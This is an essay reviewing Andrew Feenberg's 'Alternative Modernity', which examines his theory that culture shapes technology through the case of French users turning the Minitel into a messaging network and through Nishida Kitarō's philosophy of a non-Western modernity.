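# Andrew Feenberg's Alternative Modernity (1995): the Minitel, Japan and the cultural shaping of technology

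## The book's central claim: technical principles do not settle design

*Alternative Modernity* (University of California Press, 1995) is a book of linked essays by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg on the relation between technology and culture in modern societies. Feenberg argues that engineering knowledge leaves room for choice in how people design technology, and that social groups make these choices according to their own interests and values. He concludes that a society with different values could be modern in a different way. He supports the argument with case studies, including the French computer network Minitel and Japan's response to modernization.

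Feenberg took his doctorate under Herbert Marcuse at the University of California, San Diego, in 1973, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He taught philosophy at San Diego State University until 2003, then took a research chair in the philosophy of technology at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx and Freud to criticise capitalist society. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno were its other leading figures, and Jürgen Habermas led its next generation. Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, a study of Feenberg's work, says the earlier theorists linked technology with "instrumental reason", roughly reasoning about means without regard to ends. Marcuse was more hopeful than the others. He thought that young people with technical training might refuse the jobs waiting for them and use their skills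 to improve human life. Feenberg, who took part in the Paris uprising of May 1968, kept that hope, and in the 1995 book he tries to get past what he calls the "frozen opposition" between supporters and opponents of technology.

Each of the book's four parts pairs philosophy with a concrete case: Marcuse with spy films and science fiction about nuclear disaster; theories of technocracy in Adorno, Michel Foucault and Habermas with a dispute over AIDS drug trials; the French postmodern theorist Jean-François Lyotard with the Minitel; and the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitarō with *The Master of Go*, a novel by Kawabata Yasunari about a championship board game. Most chapters began as separate articles, published between 1970 and 1994, which Feenberg reworked heavily. The cases are therefore not steps in one proof, and the thesis that connects them appears mainly in the Introduction, which builds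 on Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991).

### From several workable designs to one obvious design

In *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg accepts that a successful design has to respect technical principles, since some devices work and others do not. But he argues that engineers can often reach the same or a similar objective with several designs, and that often no decisive technical reason favours one of them. He calls this underdetermination, a term borrowed from the philosophy of science, where the Duhem-Quine principle holds that scientists never have logically compelling reasons for preferring one competing theory to another.

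Feenberg argues that because technical principles do not settle the final choice of design, it depends on the "fit" between the design and the interests and beliefs of the groups with influence over it. These groups include business owners, technicians, customers, politicians and officials. They offer or withhold money, define what the device is for, and fit it into arrangements that already suit them. Feenberg therefore sees a finished technology as the result of a negotiation, with little influence from the people excluded from it.

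Feenberg's essay *Democratic Rationalization*, first published in 1992, illustrates the point with the early bicycle, an example taken from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Nineteenth-century riders could choose between a sportsman's machine with a high front wheel, which was fast but unstable, and a "safety" model with two equal wheels, which was slower but better for getting about. The two shared the market for years and neither grew out of the other, though in hindsight the high wheeler is easily mistaken for a clumsy stage on the way to the modern bicycle. The safety model won, and all later improvements went into it. Feenberg finds two kinds of underdetermination in this case. Several solutions can fit one problem, but people can also disagree about what the problem is, as they did here over whether the bicycle was for sport or transport. He considers the second kind more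 conclusive and harder to grasp.

Sociologists of technology use the word "closure" for the point at which such a dispute ends and people take the definition of the device for granted. The device is then a "black box", because people no longer ask what went into it. Feenberg adds his own term, "technical code", for the features of a technology that express, in technical form, the values and beliefs that prevailed when people designed it. In his example, manufacturers make workplace tools and machines for adult hands and heights because societies such as Britain expelled children from the factory at a certain point in history, and designers followed. Building for adults now looks like plain good engineering, although workers are not necessarily adults.

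When the British Parliament debated the Factory Bill of 1844, factory owners treated child labour as a requirement of their machines. Their spokesman, Sir J. Graham, warned against any step "that may be fatal to commerce and manufactures". The regulators won, and the predicted ruin did not follow. Children became pupils instead of workers and later entered the labour market with more skill and discipline, which designers came to rely on.

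This is good evidence that a social decision can shape a machine's design, but weaker evidence that engineers choose freely between equally good designs. Once the workforce is adult, a bench at adult height is the better bench, and the choice was made earlier, in the law. William Rehg, who reviewed Feenberg's later collection *Between Reason and Experience* (2010) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, considers a general form of this objection, which is that once a device's purpose is completely specified, the available materials and the laws of physics will settle the rest. Rehg thinks anyone who argues this has already granted Feenberg's point, since the full purpose includes the social choices. That seems right, but it means Feenberg has to show in each case that people could reasonably have wanted something else from the device, and that what they wanted changed how it was built.

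### Determinism and the Weberian view

Feenberg opposes technological determinism, which he divides into two claims. The first is that technical progress follows a single fixed path from less to more advanced devices. The second is that social institutions must adapt to whatever current technology requires. Together, these claims imply that every developing country will arrive at the same kind of society. Feenberg cites the bicycle as evidence against the first claim and child labour as evidence against the second.

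Feenberg also uses the example of the steamboat boiler. After several deadly explosions in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to build safer boilers, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute gave Congress detailed recommendations. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted. Congress passed effective rules only in 1852, by which time some 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. Thicker walls and safety valves then brought the accident rate down sharply. Feenberg points out that engineers had known much of what to do for years, so technical knowledge cannot have decided what counted as a proper boiler. He also denies that safety was a "trade-off" against cost, because once the code was in place nobody priced the thick wall as an optional extra. This overreaches a little, because the thicker wall still cost money. People had stopped counting it as a separate expense, which reflects their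 bookkeeping and morals more than the boiler itself.

Feenberg sees a broader habit of thought behind determinism. He calls it the Weberian view, after the German sociologist Max Weber, who described modern life as the steady growth of calculation and control. On this view, technology rests only on knowledge of causes, and values are subjective preferences outside it. Habermas holds that ethical norms have their own rationality, but he too keeps them separate from technology. Feenberg calls the Weberian view "deeply ethnocentric". If technology contains no values, then modern Western technology is simply technology, and other cultures can add only customs and decoration to it. In a later essay, *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, he warns that nobody can take cultural diversity for granted until the old expectation of a single model of modernity is refuted, because technology will keep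 spreading into social life and leave less room for cultures to differ.

Feenberg's solution is the technical code, because it places values inside the device. But the examples of bicycles, boilers and factory benches all come from Britain and the United States, so they show only that designs vary with the interests of groups within one civilization. A different modernity would require designs to vary with a whole culture, across central technologies and over a long time. Underdetermination makes this possible but does not show that it is likely, so the rest of the argument depends on the Japanese chapters.

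### Why Feenberg calls public intervention democratic

The more immediate use of the thesis is political. Technical codes affect where people live, what they eat and how doctors treat them, and Feenberg follows the political theorist Langdon Winner in regarding technology as a kind of legislation. Corporate owners, military officials and professional bodies write most of it. Feenberg argues that they channel progress in a direction compatible with their interests, but he does not accuse them of holding it back. The market makes them respond to many real needs, but buyers acting individually do not debate a design or coordinate their demands.

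Feenberg therefore wants more people to take part in design. Some will protest, and others will practise what he calls re-appropriation, changing a technology after its release by putting it to new uses, as French users did when they turned the Minitel towards messaging. He calls such action democratic, even without a vote, because it increases people's agency, their power to act on the conditions in which they live.

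Feenberg uses AIDS patients as his example of protest. He argues that the rules of medical experiments served scientific research and product testing, and that they protected subjects from exploitation but ignored dying patients' wish to take part. Patients attacked the rules and negotiated changes. On 11 October 1988, an estimated 1,500 protesters from the group ACT UP disrupted the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, according to the website of the television channel History. A year later, a "parallel track" allowed the early release of treatments to terminal patients.

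A sceptic will ask whom these patients represented, since nobody elected them. Feenberg accepts that it is sometimes hard to tell whether the outcome of a technical dispute matches what the public wants. He replies by drawing on the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who held that a democratic society should give people opportunities to develop their capacities. Feenberg takes this to mean that any public activity that does so is democratic, provided it respects civil rights. The reply works only for readers who accept this broad meaning of "democratic". A small, well-organised group could gain a great deal of agency and still obtain a design that most people would reject, and those people would have no grounds for complaint under Macpherson's principle. Feenberg presents the Introduction's answers as starting points.

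Another worry is that lay people will damage expert work. Professionals fought hard for their independence, and the public might not want to interfere if it knew the drawbacks. Feenberg answers with historical examples. Hospitals once fiercely resisted letting husbands into the labour room, but it became routine after women's organisations pressed for it in the 1970s. Similar disputes led to emergency exits in buildings and limits on radiation exposure. In each case professionals absorbed the demand into their standards, forgot that protesters had forced it on them, and now defend it as pure expertise. He concludes that a profession is autonomous because it can translate politics into technical terms. He adds that early protest can expose problems that powerful insiders would prefer to leave alone, and he thinks it might have spared the nuclear industry some of its later troubles.

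Feenberg chose these examples knowing how they turned out, which weakens them as evidence. Demands that experts rightly refused have left no trace in the standards, so a history of standards will always make the protesters look right. The AIDS case is more useful because other writers have examined it closely. Steven Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, found that American activists did change how researchers produced medical knowledge, but that they first had to make themselves credible to researchers and officials. By then they were hardly lay people in the sense the objection assumes. An activist from those years recalls in The Nation (2023) that faster approval was only part of the campaign. Many of the drugs awaiting approval did not work well enough, so the activists also fought to change how researchers designed and ran trials. The same writer complains that patient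 groups today remember the demand for speed and forget the demand for better evidence. Lay pressure can evidently improve expert work or weaken it, depending on what people ask for and how much they have learned.

Robert Pippin, a philosopher who had edited a volume on Marcuse with Feenberg, doubts that any of this addresses the real problem. He argues that modern people have lost the shared beliefs that once guided their lives, and that productive efficiency is the only value they still share. They want more goods, which technology supplies, and in his view they would ask for the same things if they had more say over design.

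Feenberg replies first that even if Pippin is right about the endless demand for goods, it matters whether an authoritarian or a democratic system meets it. The same technology puts managers and workers, or doctors and patients, in opposing positions, and the distribution of control affects safety, hours and skills. In poorer countries it can determine whether a working subsistence economy survives. Second, he denies that modern societies lack shared values. They agree on a good deal, but they record the agreement in zoning rules, professional regulations and technical designs, which philosophers overlook. Most people believe, for example, that Paris is beautiful and should be preserved, and that medicine should serve patients.

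The Paris example is a good one, since city planners accept real costs for the sake of beauty. But Feenberg's list of things modern people "know" also includes that lower labour costs are more desirable than protecting workers' skills, which is Pippin's point. One can conclude at most that efficiency competes with other values in technical codes, and how often those values prevail is an open question. This is still an important gain for the book, because if a sense of beauty can enter a building code in Paris, a Japanese sense of beauty could in principle enter a technical code in Japan.

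### Later criticism

Critics writing in English have concentrated on Feenberg's later books. The ten essays in *Democratizing Technology* (2006), edited by Tyler Veak, deal primarily with *Questioning Technology* (1999). A common complaint is that Feenberg describes the problem better than he solves it. Alexander Thomas makes this complaint about *Technosystem* (2017) in Theory, Culture & Society, and Rehg makes a similar point about *Between Reason and Experience*, which contains later versions of the Minitel and Nishida studies. To Rehg, scattered interventions from below look weak beside corporations that influence the media, politics and everyday consumption, and Feenberg's recommendations remain "somewhat elusive".

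The strongest criticism comes from Gerald Doppelt, whom Feenberg had thanked in the preface of the 1995 book. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, written as part of the debate over *Questioning Technology*, Doppelt accepts that Feenberg has dispelled technology's appearance of necessity and shown whose interests particular designs contain. But he disputes the step from there to democratic control of all technical design. A design may depend on contingent interests, but it does not follow that everyone should have a say in it, and Doppelt argues that Feenberg lacks the ethical resources to justify that conclusion. Feenberg published a response in 2001.

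The objection also applies to *Alternative Modernity*, where the same step rests on the value of agency. Dying AIDS patients wanted experimental drugs at once, while future patients needed trials reliable enough to show which drugs worked. Underdetermination explains why researchers could design trials to favour either group. Feenberg's principle is a reason to hear both, but it gives no way of ranking their interests when they conflict.

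## How French users turned the Minitel from an information service into a messaging medium

Feenberg's most detailed example of the public changing a technology is Teletel, a national computer network that the French telephone company opened in the early 1980s. Teletel used videotex, which sent pages from a distant computer over the telephone line to a small screen in the home. People soon called the whole system the Minitel, after its terminal. Officials built it to give households quick access to information, but many of its heaviest users preferred to chat with strangers.

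In *From Information to Communication*, an earlier version of chapter 7 of *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg treats the Minitel episode as a practical test of a theory. Sociologists had predicted an "information age", in which knowledge would become the basis of the economy and daily life would depend on fast access to data. The French government acted on this prediction, but users turned the Minitel into a messaging medium.

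### A network for delivering information

In 1978 two senior civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, wrote a report for President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on how France should computerise. They expected "telematics", their word for computers combined with telecommunications, to change society as radically as the industrial revolution had, and they wanted the state to lead. A national videotex service would get the public used to computers and give French manufacturers a protected home market for terminals before they began exporting. The telephone administration had a more immediate motive. It had become French industry's largest customer while modernising a backward telephone network, and its suppliers would need new orders once most homes had a telephone.

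Videotex needed services to attract users and users to attract services. Britain launched its system, Prestel, three years before the French began, but had not solved this problem. Prestel used the television set, so it competed with television programmes, and customers had to buy an expensive decoder. At first, other organisations could not connect their own computers to it. Prestel gained only 76,000 subscribers in five years.

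The French telephone company gave the terminals away and justified the expense with an electronic telephone directory that people could consult only by Minitel. Feenberg calls the directory an "excuse" for getting a huge number of terminals into homes. The company delivered the first 4,000 in 1981 and had distributed over 5 million by 1991. The OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) gives a higher figure of 6 million by October 1991. The directory was also popular. In 1988, 85 per cent of Minitel users had consulted it in the previous month.

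Newspaper publishers fought the original plan because they feared for their advertising revenue and distrusted a state that would control both the telephone lines and the screens. After the Socialists came to power in 1981, the government limited the telephone company to the directory and let anyone with a publisher's licence connect a computer and sell a service. It dropped the licence requirement in 1986. The telephone company charged users for connection time on their telephone bills and passed a share to the service provider. This arrangement was called the Kiosk, after the newsstands of Paris.

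### From a feedback channel to "pink" messaging

Users first departed from the plan during the trial at Vélizy, near Paris. The organisers had included a message system for sending comments to the project team, but participants used it for general discussion. In 1982, hackers broke into the technical support facility of an information service called Grétel and used it to exchange messages with other people connected at the same time. According to Feenberg, Grétel's operators put up a "feeble (perhaps feigned) resistance", then adopted the invention and made a fortune.

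Other firms copied them, with names like "Désiropolis" and "Sextel". A newcomer chose a pseudonym, filled in a short "curriculum vitae", read those of the other people online and picked someone to talk to. The conversations were often erotic, and the French called them "pink" messaging.

In the summer of 1985, hundreds of thousands of users switching between chat services overloaded Transpac, the national data network that carried Teletel's traffic. The network crashed, and banks and government agencies lost their connections. By 1987, messaging took up 40 per cent of the hours people spent on Teletel at home, although only a minority of users took part.

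Some of the new uses were more serious. Students coordinated a national strike in 1986 through the messaging service of the newspaper *Libération*, which offered discussion groups, hourly news and a game mocking the Minister of Education. The service quickly received 3,000 messages from all over the country. Politicians used Teletel to talk to constituents, a Paris medical school tried it for teaching, and a psychological service gave advice on personal problems.

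### How the design hindered messaging and also allowed it

The Minitel supports Feenberg's thesis about design only if users changed how the system worked as well as what they did with it. The terminal was poorly suited to conversation. Its function keys were for searching through pages of data, and its keyboard was too clumsy for touch-typing. Users coped by inventing a shorthand full of slang and abbreviations.

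The network was also poorly suited to messaging. It was star-shaped, with each terminal connected to a central "host" computer that held the information, and Minitels could not call each other directly as telephones can. Two people could exchange messages only if both were connected to the same host and it was running a program to pass text between them.

Other decisions made such programs possible. The designers had considered naming the function keys "City" and "Street", to suit the directory, but chose general names such as "Guide" and "Back", which any service could use. They also feared that people would refuse a computer or office machine in the living room, so they presented the Minitel as a small accessory to the telephone. Feenberg thinks this disguise encouraged people to converse through it, since they already used the telephone for talking.

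Open access for service providers probably mattered more. In IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* (2017), the historians Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll contrast Teletel with Prestel, where a Post Office mainframe held all the content. French providers ran their own machines, so a small firm could write a chat program without asking the telephone company to redesign anything. Providers also had a financial reason to offer chat, because the Kiosk paid them by the minute and a conversation could last all evening, while looking up a train took only a few minutes.

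Users therefore changed the software on the hosts and left the terminal much as it was. Feenberg expected a more fundamental change, and pointed to Minicom, a planned service that would give every Minitel owner an electronic mailbox, as a sign that Teletel was becoming a universal network like the telephone. Several years later, the OECD still considered Teletel's lack of electronic mail a reason the internet would keep its advantage.

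Mailland and Driscoll give a better example of users changing the hardware, one that Feenberg's essay leaves out. In late 1984 engineers added a feature that saved the last page a user had visited. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, owners returned some 3,000 terminals in protest, and the telephone administration dropped the feature.

### The telephone parallel, and the lesson

Feenberg compares the Minitel with the early telephone, drawing on the sociologist Claude Fischer. American telephone companies first advertised the telephone as an aid to commerce and resisted its use for chatting, but women gradually made it part of their social lives. In 1909 a company official complained that the telephone was "going beyond its original design", because so many customers used it for entertainment and social calls. By the 1930s socializing was an accepted use of the telephone in the United States.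 In France the change took longer, and the early telephone had erotic associations too. The phone company there worried so much about the virtue of its female operators that it replaced them with men at night.

Feenberg concludes that a system is unfinished until users have tested it, and that what they add can redefine it. He calls this re-appropriation, and it changes the system as well as people's opinion of it. Feenberg (2014), in *Great Refusal or Long March*, says that hackers and then millions of ordinary users "layered" the Minitel with communicative functions, and that new software on the system reflected the change. Using a Minitel as a doorstop would not be re-appropriation in this sense, because it would not affect how later Minitels were designed.

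The telephone makes the lesson more general, but it also creates a difficulty for the book. Feenberg writes that the social possibilities of such devices are "undoubtedly inherent in the very nature of mediated communication". In another essay, *From the Information Age to the Communication Age*, he adds the example of South Korea, where the government promoted fast internet connections to modernise the country and young people used them to play games and meet friends. If Americans, French people and Koreans all use networks to socialise, then people everywhere seem to want much the same thing. That counts against the planners' theory of the information age, which was wrong about what people wanted, but it doesn't support the idea that different cultures will take technology in different directions.

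### How much did the users decide?

Feenberg had some inside knowledge of Teletel because he worked for the French telephone company in the early 1980s, but he says he has no new data. He interprets the findings of French researchers, relying above all on Marie Marchand's history of the Minitel. His interpretation depends a good deal on who did what at Grétel, and his own accounts of this differ. In the earlier version of chapter 7, the operators may only have pretended to resist. In the later retelling, they were "furious at first" and gave in because the telephone company paid them for each minute of connection. Messaging spread because it made money in both versions, but if the resistance was feigned, the operators were partners in the change from the start.

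Mailland and Driscoll, who do not mention Grétel in their IEEE Spectrum account, give entrepreneurs much of the credit for pink messaging. These entrepreneurs employed *animatrices* to keep customers talking for as long as possible. The *animatrices* were often young men posing as women, and some used software that let them hold several conversations at once. Some firms also used automated programs to lure users from one chat room to another. Paid staff and programs therefore produced an unknown share of the traffic, and some customers would presumably have spent less time online without them.

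Feenberg's traffic figures hold up better, at least for 1987. The OECD estimates that people spent 2 million hours a month on messaging that year, close to half of all consumer use and somewhat more than Feenberg's 40 per cent. But 1987 was near the peak. Excluding the directory, messaging's share of consumer time was 34.6 per cent in 1988 and 26.9 per cent in 1992. With business use and the directory included, its shares for those years were 19 and 15.2 per cent. By 1992 people were spending more time on the directory than on messaging.

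Counting hours also overstates the importance of chat, because someone who checks a bank balance in three minutes has used the system as successfully as someone who flirts for three hours. Feenberg's later essay changes the 40 per cent to a share of the system's revenues, which is a different quantity. The figure for hours is preferable because the earlier essay gives a source for it.

The state also played a larger part in this change than accounts of a popular takeover suggest. *De l'abonné au minitéliste* (Thierry, 2016) argues that French telecommunications research helped to bring about new uses and new kinds of user, partly through a policy of mobilising the public. Officials had also learned at Vélizy, before the hack, that people liked to send each other messages. *A Cultural Battle* (Dauncey, 1997), however, is closer to Feenberg's picture of the planners. It describes the early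 Minitel as a "supply-led, top-down-imposed technology" that took little account of what the public wanted.

Officials resisted what users had made of the network. In 1987 several members of parliament denounced the chat lines, and the telecommunications minister, Gérard Longuet, called it immoral to spend billions in public funds so that a few services could "enrich themselves shamelessly". Companies blocked the dialling code that chat lines shared with other consumer services, and between January and November monthly calls to it fell by about a quarter. The government and the telephone company then introduced a code of conduct and promoted business services, which grew quickly for several years. The reform limited the change but did not undo it, as messaging remained the leading consumer service, second only to the directory.

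Feenberg concludes that "ordinary people overrode the intentions of planners and designers". Earlier in the essay he gives a more careful account, in which state ambition, the civil service's ideal of equal provision and a strong culture of opposition combined to produce a result that no single group would have chosen at the start. The evidence fits this account better. Users discovered that the network was good for meeting people, but they could do so because the state had given them terminals and opened the network to outside firms, which then turned the discovery into an industry. Teletel did become a medium of communication, but most users still used it mainly as an information service.

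### Is erotic chat democratic?

In the Center for American Progress' *Online Since the '80s*, an interview about the Minitel and online communities, Feenberg calls what happened on Teletel "democratic rationalization", or large-scale innovation from below. He says the idea of human communication on computer networks has become extremely important, even if one could make fun of the French for seeking dates. The essay adds that pink messaging changed what people thought the network was for, and that its profits helped to pay for experiments in education, health and news.

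Feenberg also finds some value in the chat itself. Teletel's planners imagined a user who chose rationally from a menu drawn up by some authority, a role people already played enough at work and in government offices. In the chat, pseudonyms let people decide how to present themselves, and they couldn't see each other's disapproval. Feenberg regards this as a small escape from an impersonal society, though he notes that it also weakened people's sense that the others were real.

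This is a fair defence of pink messaging as a form of freedom, and it fits Feenberg's broad definition of democracy as the growth of people's agency. It is less convincing as evidence that the public can govern technology. The chatters did not deliberate about what Teletel should be, and they were a minority whose messaging once knocked the banks offline. The OECD also reports that, despite the free terminals, people with more education and higher incomes were far more likely to own a Minitel and use its services.

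The student strike and the protest against saved pages are better evidence, since in both cases people acted together for a public purpose. The strikers needed the messaging that the chat lines had made popular, so Feenberg is right to connect the strike to the chat lines. A network that people can use to organise a strike is useful for democracy, but it does not follow that they control it.

### An internet run by a few companies

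Use of the Minitel peaked in 1993, and the network closed in 2012. The internet seemed at first to confirm what Feenberg had learned from the Minitel. In the Center for American Progress interview, he recalls that the early networks "didn't really know what they were for", which gave ordinary people room to innovate. He already worried that this room would disappear as people moved to privately owned mobile networks. In *Great Refusal or Long March*, Feenberg was still fairly hopeful. He argued that Teletel's central control had allowed the telephone company to bill everyone efficiently, whereas the internet was "technically unsuited" to the kind of control capitalism had exercised over factories.

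Feenberg has since become gloomier. In *The Internet as network, world, co-construction, and mode of governance*, Feenberg (2019) writes that it is "very much in doubt" whether the internet has kept its democratic promise. He describes three models competing to define it: a commercial one based on entertainment and advertising, a community one based on social life and public debate, and a political one based on covert propaganda. In his view none has won yet, so closure is still some way off. He also refuses to reduce what people do on Facebook to the company's business, because friends who talk there are still talking to each other even though Facebook profits from it.

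In a later essay, *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg says more bluntly that the internet "has come under the control of a few large corporations", and he attributes the spread of surveillance and targeted advertising directly to that control. He notes that privacy advocates want to return to the decentralised structure of earlier years.

The Minitel complicates this remedy, because in some respects the centralised French system protected its users better. Mailland and Driscoll explain in IEEE Spectrum that chat services never learned their customers' names, since the telephone company did the billing, and that the bill gave one total without listing the services a customer had visited. Providers who earned money from connection time had little need for advertising and so no reason to build files on their users, although they did have a reason to waste their time, as the OECD complained.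 A network's source of revenue seems to matter at least as much as whether it is centralised.

Feenberg still believes in users as critics of technology. In an interview with McCarthy published in 2023, he cites Plato's remark that the person who uses a product knows it better than its maker, though he prefers to say that users' and makers' knowledge complement each other. He expects most public interventions to come after a technology's release, when it has affected people enough for them to have an opinion. He doubts that formal institutions such as citizen juries will matter as much as protests, lawsuits and boycotts.

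He also concedes that online manipulation misleads many people, which is a serious problem for a theory that relies on users to correct a technology's makers. Waiting until after release to make those corrections has also become riskier. A French household that disliked the saved-page feature in 1984 could return the terminal and still telephone its friends, whereas someone who leaves a social network today may lose touch with the people on it.

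## Nishida's case for a modernity that is not Western

Feenberg's evidence from outside the West comes from Japan, above all from the philosopher Nishida Kitarō (1870-1945). Nishida grew up while Japan was rapidly importing Western institutions after more than two centuries of near-isolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nishida Kitarō* (2005), he studied Western philosophy in Tokyo, practised meditation under Zen masters and became a professor at Kyoto in 1914. His colleagues and students there became known as the Kyoto School.

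In *The Problem of Modernity in the Philosophy of Nishida*, an earlier version of chapter 8 of *Alternative Modernity*, Feenberg (1994) describes the dilemma that Nishida's generation inherited. The Japanese could refuse modern science and stay loyal to their past, give up their way of life to acquire the technical means of resisting the West, or borrow Western tools for defence and other practical purposes while keeping their own spiritual values. Reformers in nineteenth-century China had a slogan for this last policy: Chinese learning for principles, Western learning for applications.

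On Feenberg's reading, Nishida rejected three possible responses to the West. Refusal came too late, because the encounter with the West had already changed Japan's history. Abandoning Japanese culture was impossible, because a people cannot drop its culture "like an old glove". Borrowing Western tools while keeping the Japanese spirit assumes that spiritual life is separate from how people work and produce things, which is close to the Weberian view that technology contains no values. Nishida wanted Japan to take over Western science completely and give it a new meaning, drawn from an Eastern understanding of experience.

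### Experience before subject and object

Nishida began with what he called "pure experience", in *An Inquiry into the Good* (1911). At the moment of seeing a colour or hearing a sound, a person has not yet thought "I am sensing this" or "this comes from an object over there". In much of modern Western philosophy, the starting point is a mind and a separate world, and the problem is how the mind can know the world. Nishida held that both develop out of an experience that comes before the division into subject and object.

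Nishida took the term "pure experience" from the American philosopher William James but changed its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nishida held that individuals form out of pure experience, so it does not belong to an individual. Feenberg adds that James used the concept only to explain things, whereas Nishida sometimes also meant a state a person can reach, like the Buddhist "no-mind". Pure experience in Nishida's sense also includes culture. A haiku, for example, presents nature with all its emotional and historical associations instead of stripping them away to reach the bare physical facts.

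Nishida's debt to James is awkward because he hoped to express something Japanese. Feenberg answers that James had broken with traditional Western metaphysics, so his work was a good point of entry for an outsider. That explains Nishida's choice, but it also means that an American could reach much the same starting point by criticising his own tradition, so whatever is distinctively Japanese in Nishida's philosophy has to lie in what he built from there.

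### Four levels of place

From the mid-1920s Nishida recast the idea as a theory of *basho*, or "place", the field in which things appear and take on their relations. Feenberg arranges the theory in four levels, each a wider context for the one before. The judgement that a horse is running can illustrate these levels.

1. **Knowledge of nature.** "Horse" and "running" are general terms that fit many animals, and general terms alone never add up to this particular horse. The judgement also leaves out the person making it.
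2. **The self.** This level brings in the person who knows and acts. But facts alone give such a person no reason to prefer one action to another.
3. **The world of values.** The person belongs to a culture, which supplies ideas of what is good or beautiful, and so a reason to ride the horse, paint it or leave it alone.
4. **Absolute nothingness.** Beneath culture, action and knowledge lies the original unity of subject and object, which makes all of them possible.

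The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains "nothingness", which does not mean that nothing exists, by comparing it to the context of a text. Any context can be treated as another text with a context of its own, and so on without end. Nishida thought all these contexts must rest in something of a different order, which nobody can describe as a thing, since any description would give it a context too. Feenberg connects this with a Buddhist idea of action, in which people play their own part without reserve while sensing the whole that they form with others. Nothingness remains an obscure idea, and the encyclopedia notes that Nishida never combined his various descriptions of it into one coherent notion.

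### What this implies about science

Nishida concluded that "the historical world is the most concrete" and that the worlds of physics and biology are abstractions from it. Scientists arrive at these abstractions by leaving out purposes, cultures and themselves.

A scientific account can be an abstraction and still be true. In 1771 the Japanese doctor Sugita Genpaku compared the dissected body of an executed criminal with Chinese and Dutch anatomy books, and found that the Dutch book was right. Feenberg tells the story to show how liberating Western science could be in Japan. Nishida's philosophy does not cast doubt on Sugita's discovery, and he thought that nativist talk of "Japanese science" was an excuse to avoid a serious encounter with the West. He denied only that science stands outside history and can, from there, explain the cultures in which people practise it.

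His argument shows that culture affects what people investigate and what they make of the results, but not that another culture would discover different laws. In her introduction to Feenberg's *Nishida, Kawabata, and the Japanese Response to Modernity* (2019), Yoko Arisaka, a philosopher who studied under Feenberg, mentions the common view that a bridge in Bolivia or Borneo stands or falls on the same principles. Nishida does not refute this view, and Feenberg doesn't need him to, since the thesis of underdetermination already allows for it.

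### A world culture without a single culture

Nishida applied the same way of thinking to nations. Feenberg (2003) explains in *Technology in a Global World* that Nishida called the world before modern times "horizontal". Nations lay side by side, and "the world" was only an idea to them. Trade, war and migration then produced a "vertical" world in which nations struggle for pre-eminence and affect each other's lives. They need some common framework even to compete, and a dominant nation usually supplies it. In the nineteenth century Britain imposed the world market, then became one more participant in the system it had created.

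Nishida expected this contact to lead to a world culture without one way of life replacing the others. Cultures would develop through their dealings with each other while "preserving their own respective viewpoints". World culture would be a place in his technical sense, a field where cultures meet, argue and borrow from each other.

He also believed that Japan should be its centre. Japan had absorbed Chinese culture and was now absorbing Western culture, and Nishida attributed this to a "formlessness" or "emptiness" that let it hold contradictory things together. Feenberg finds two different claims here, that nations meet in world culture itself and that they meet in the leading nation. Nishida saw no conflict, because he thought an empty culture could welcome all the others without dominating them. But Britain had at least given the world a market, and Feenberg finds no explanation in Nishida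 of what Japan had to offer besides its own example.

Feenberg distinguishes Nishida's theory from *nihonjinron*, the popular literature on Japanese uniqueness that flourished in the 1960s and 1970s. Nishida thought Japan could help to change modern civilisation, including its science. The later writers accept Western science and technology as universal and look for Japanese difference in the areas of life that technical rationality has not yet reached. Their much smaller claim is compatible with the view that there is only one modernity.

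The separation is less clear where Nishida writes about Japan itself. In *The Controversial Cultural Identity of Japanese Philosophy*, Arisaka (2017) describes how writers of the 1980s attributed Japan's success in absorbing new technology to its "emptiness", and how Japanese governments promoted the idea that Japan would lead an international age. She finds echoes of Nishida's wartime writing in this rhetoric.

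### From the Greeks to the Jews

Nishida's philosophy took on a political use as Japan's war in Asia widened. In 1941 he lectured to the Emperor, a ceremonial honour that other leading scholars also received. He said that modern transport had unified the world and that nationalism could no longer mean a nation turned in on itself. Conflicts between peoples were "only natural" at such a time, he argued, and the "most worldhistorical" nation had to serve as a centre and stabilise the period. He added that any collectivism that denied the individual was out of date. Feenberg thinks the lecture can be read as a euphemistic defence of Japanese imperialism, but need not be. He thinks it also challenges totalitarianism.

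Some of Nishida's students were less ambiguous. In 1942 writers, critics and members of the Kyoto School met at a symposium called "Overcoming Modernity" to discuss how Japan could get beyond the Western form of modern life. Opinions ranged from hostility to the West to more moderate claims for Japanese culture, such as Nishitani Keiji's argument that Japan's spiritual tradition could support a modern civilisation as well as Europe's could. In separate discussions for the magazine *Chūōkōron*, Nishida's students celebrated wartime Japan's union of "moral energy" with modern technology, and treated the fighting in China as part of Asia's liberation from the West. Nishida took part in neither event. The historian Harry Harootunian later judged that the symposium had been "overcome by modernity". According to Ōsaki (2017), in *The Dialectic of Hegel and Nishida*, he meant that the speakers reaffirmed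 the Western ideologies they claimed to surpass.

In 1943 a policy institute with links to the government of General Tōjō Hideki asked Nishida for a paper on the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, the official name for the bloc of Asian countries under Japanese leadership. According to Yamazaki (2019), in *Commentary. Nishida Kitarō and 'The Principle of the New World Order'*, the army found the paper too difficult and asked for changes. Nishida refused, so somebody else rewrote it, calling the conflict a "holy war" and praising the alliance with Germany and Italy. Tōjō did not use the rewritten paper. The version in Nishida's collected works, which lacks those passages, is probably his own later revision.

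Even that version gives Japan a special mission. Nations were to form regional "particular worlds" before joining in a global one, and none was to dominate the others, but only Japan could lead East Asia. Nishida compared the war in East Asia with the Greek victory over Persia. He believed that victory had set European culture on its path, and that the war would do the same for the coming age. Feenberg calls the comparison naive and points out that Nishida never explained why Japan had to imitate Western colonialism to free Asia from it. He thinks a victorious Japan would have spent the next generation fighting guerrilla wars across the continent.

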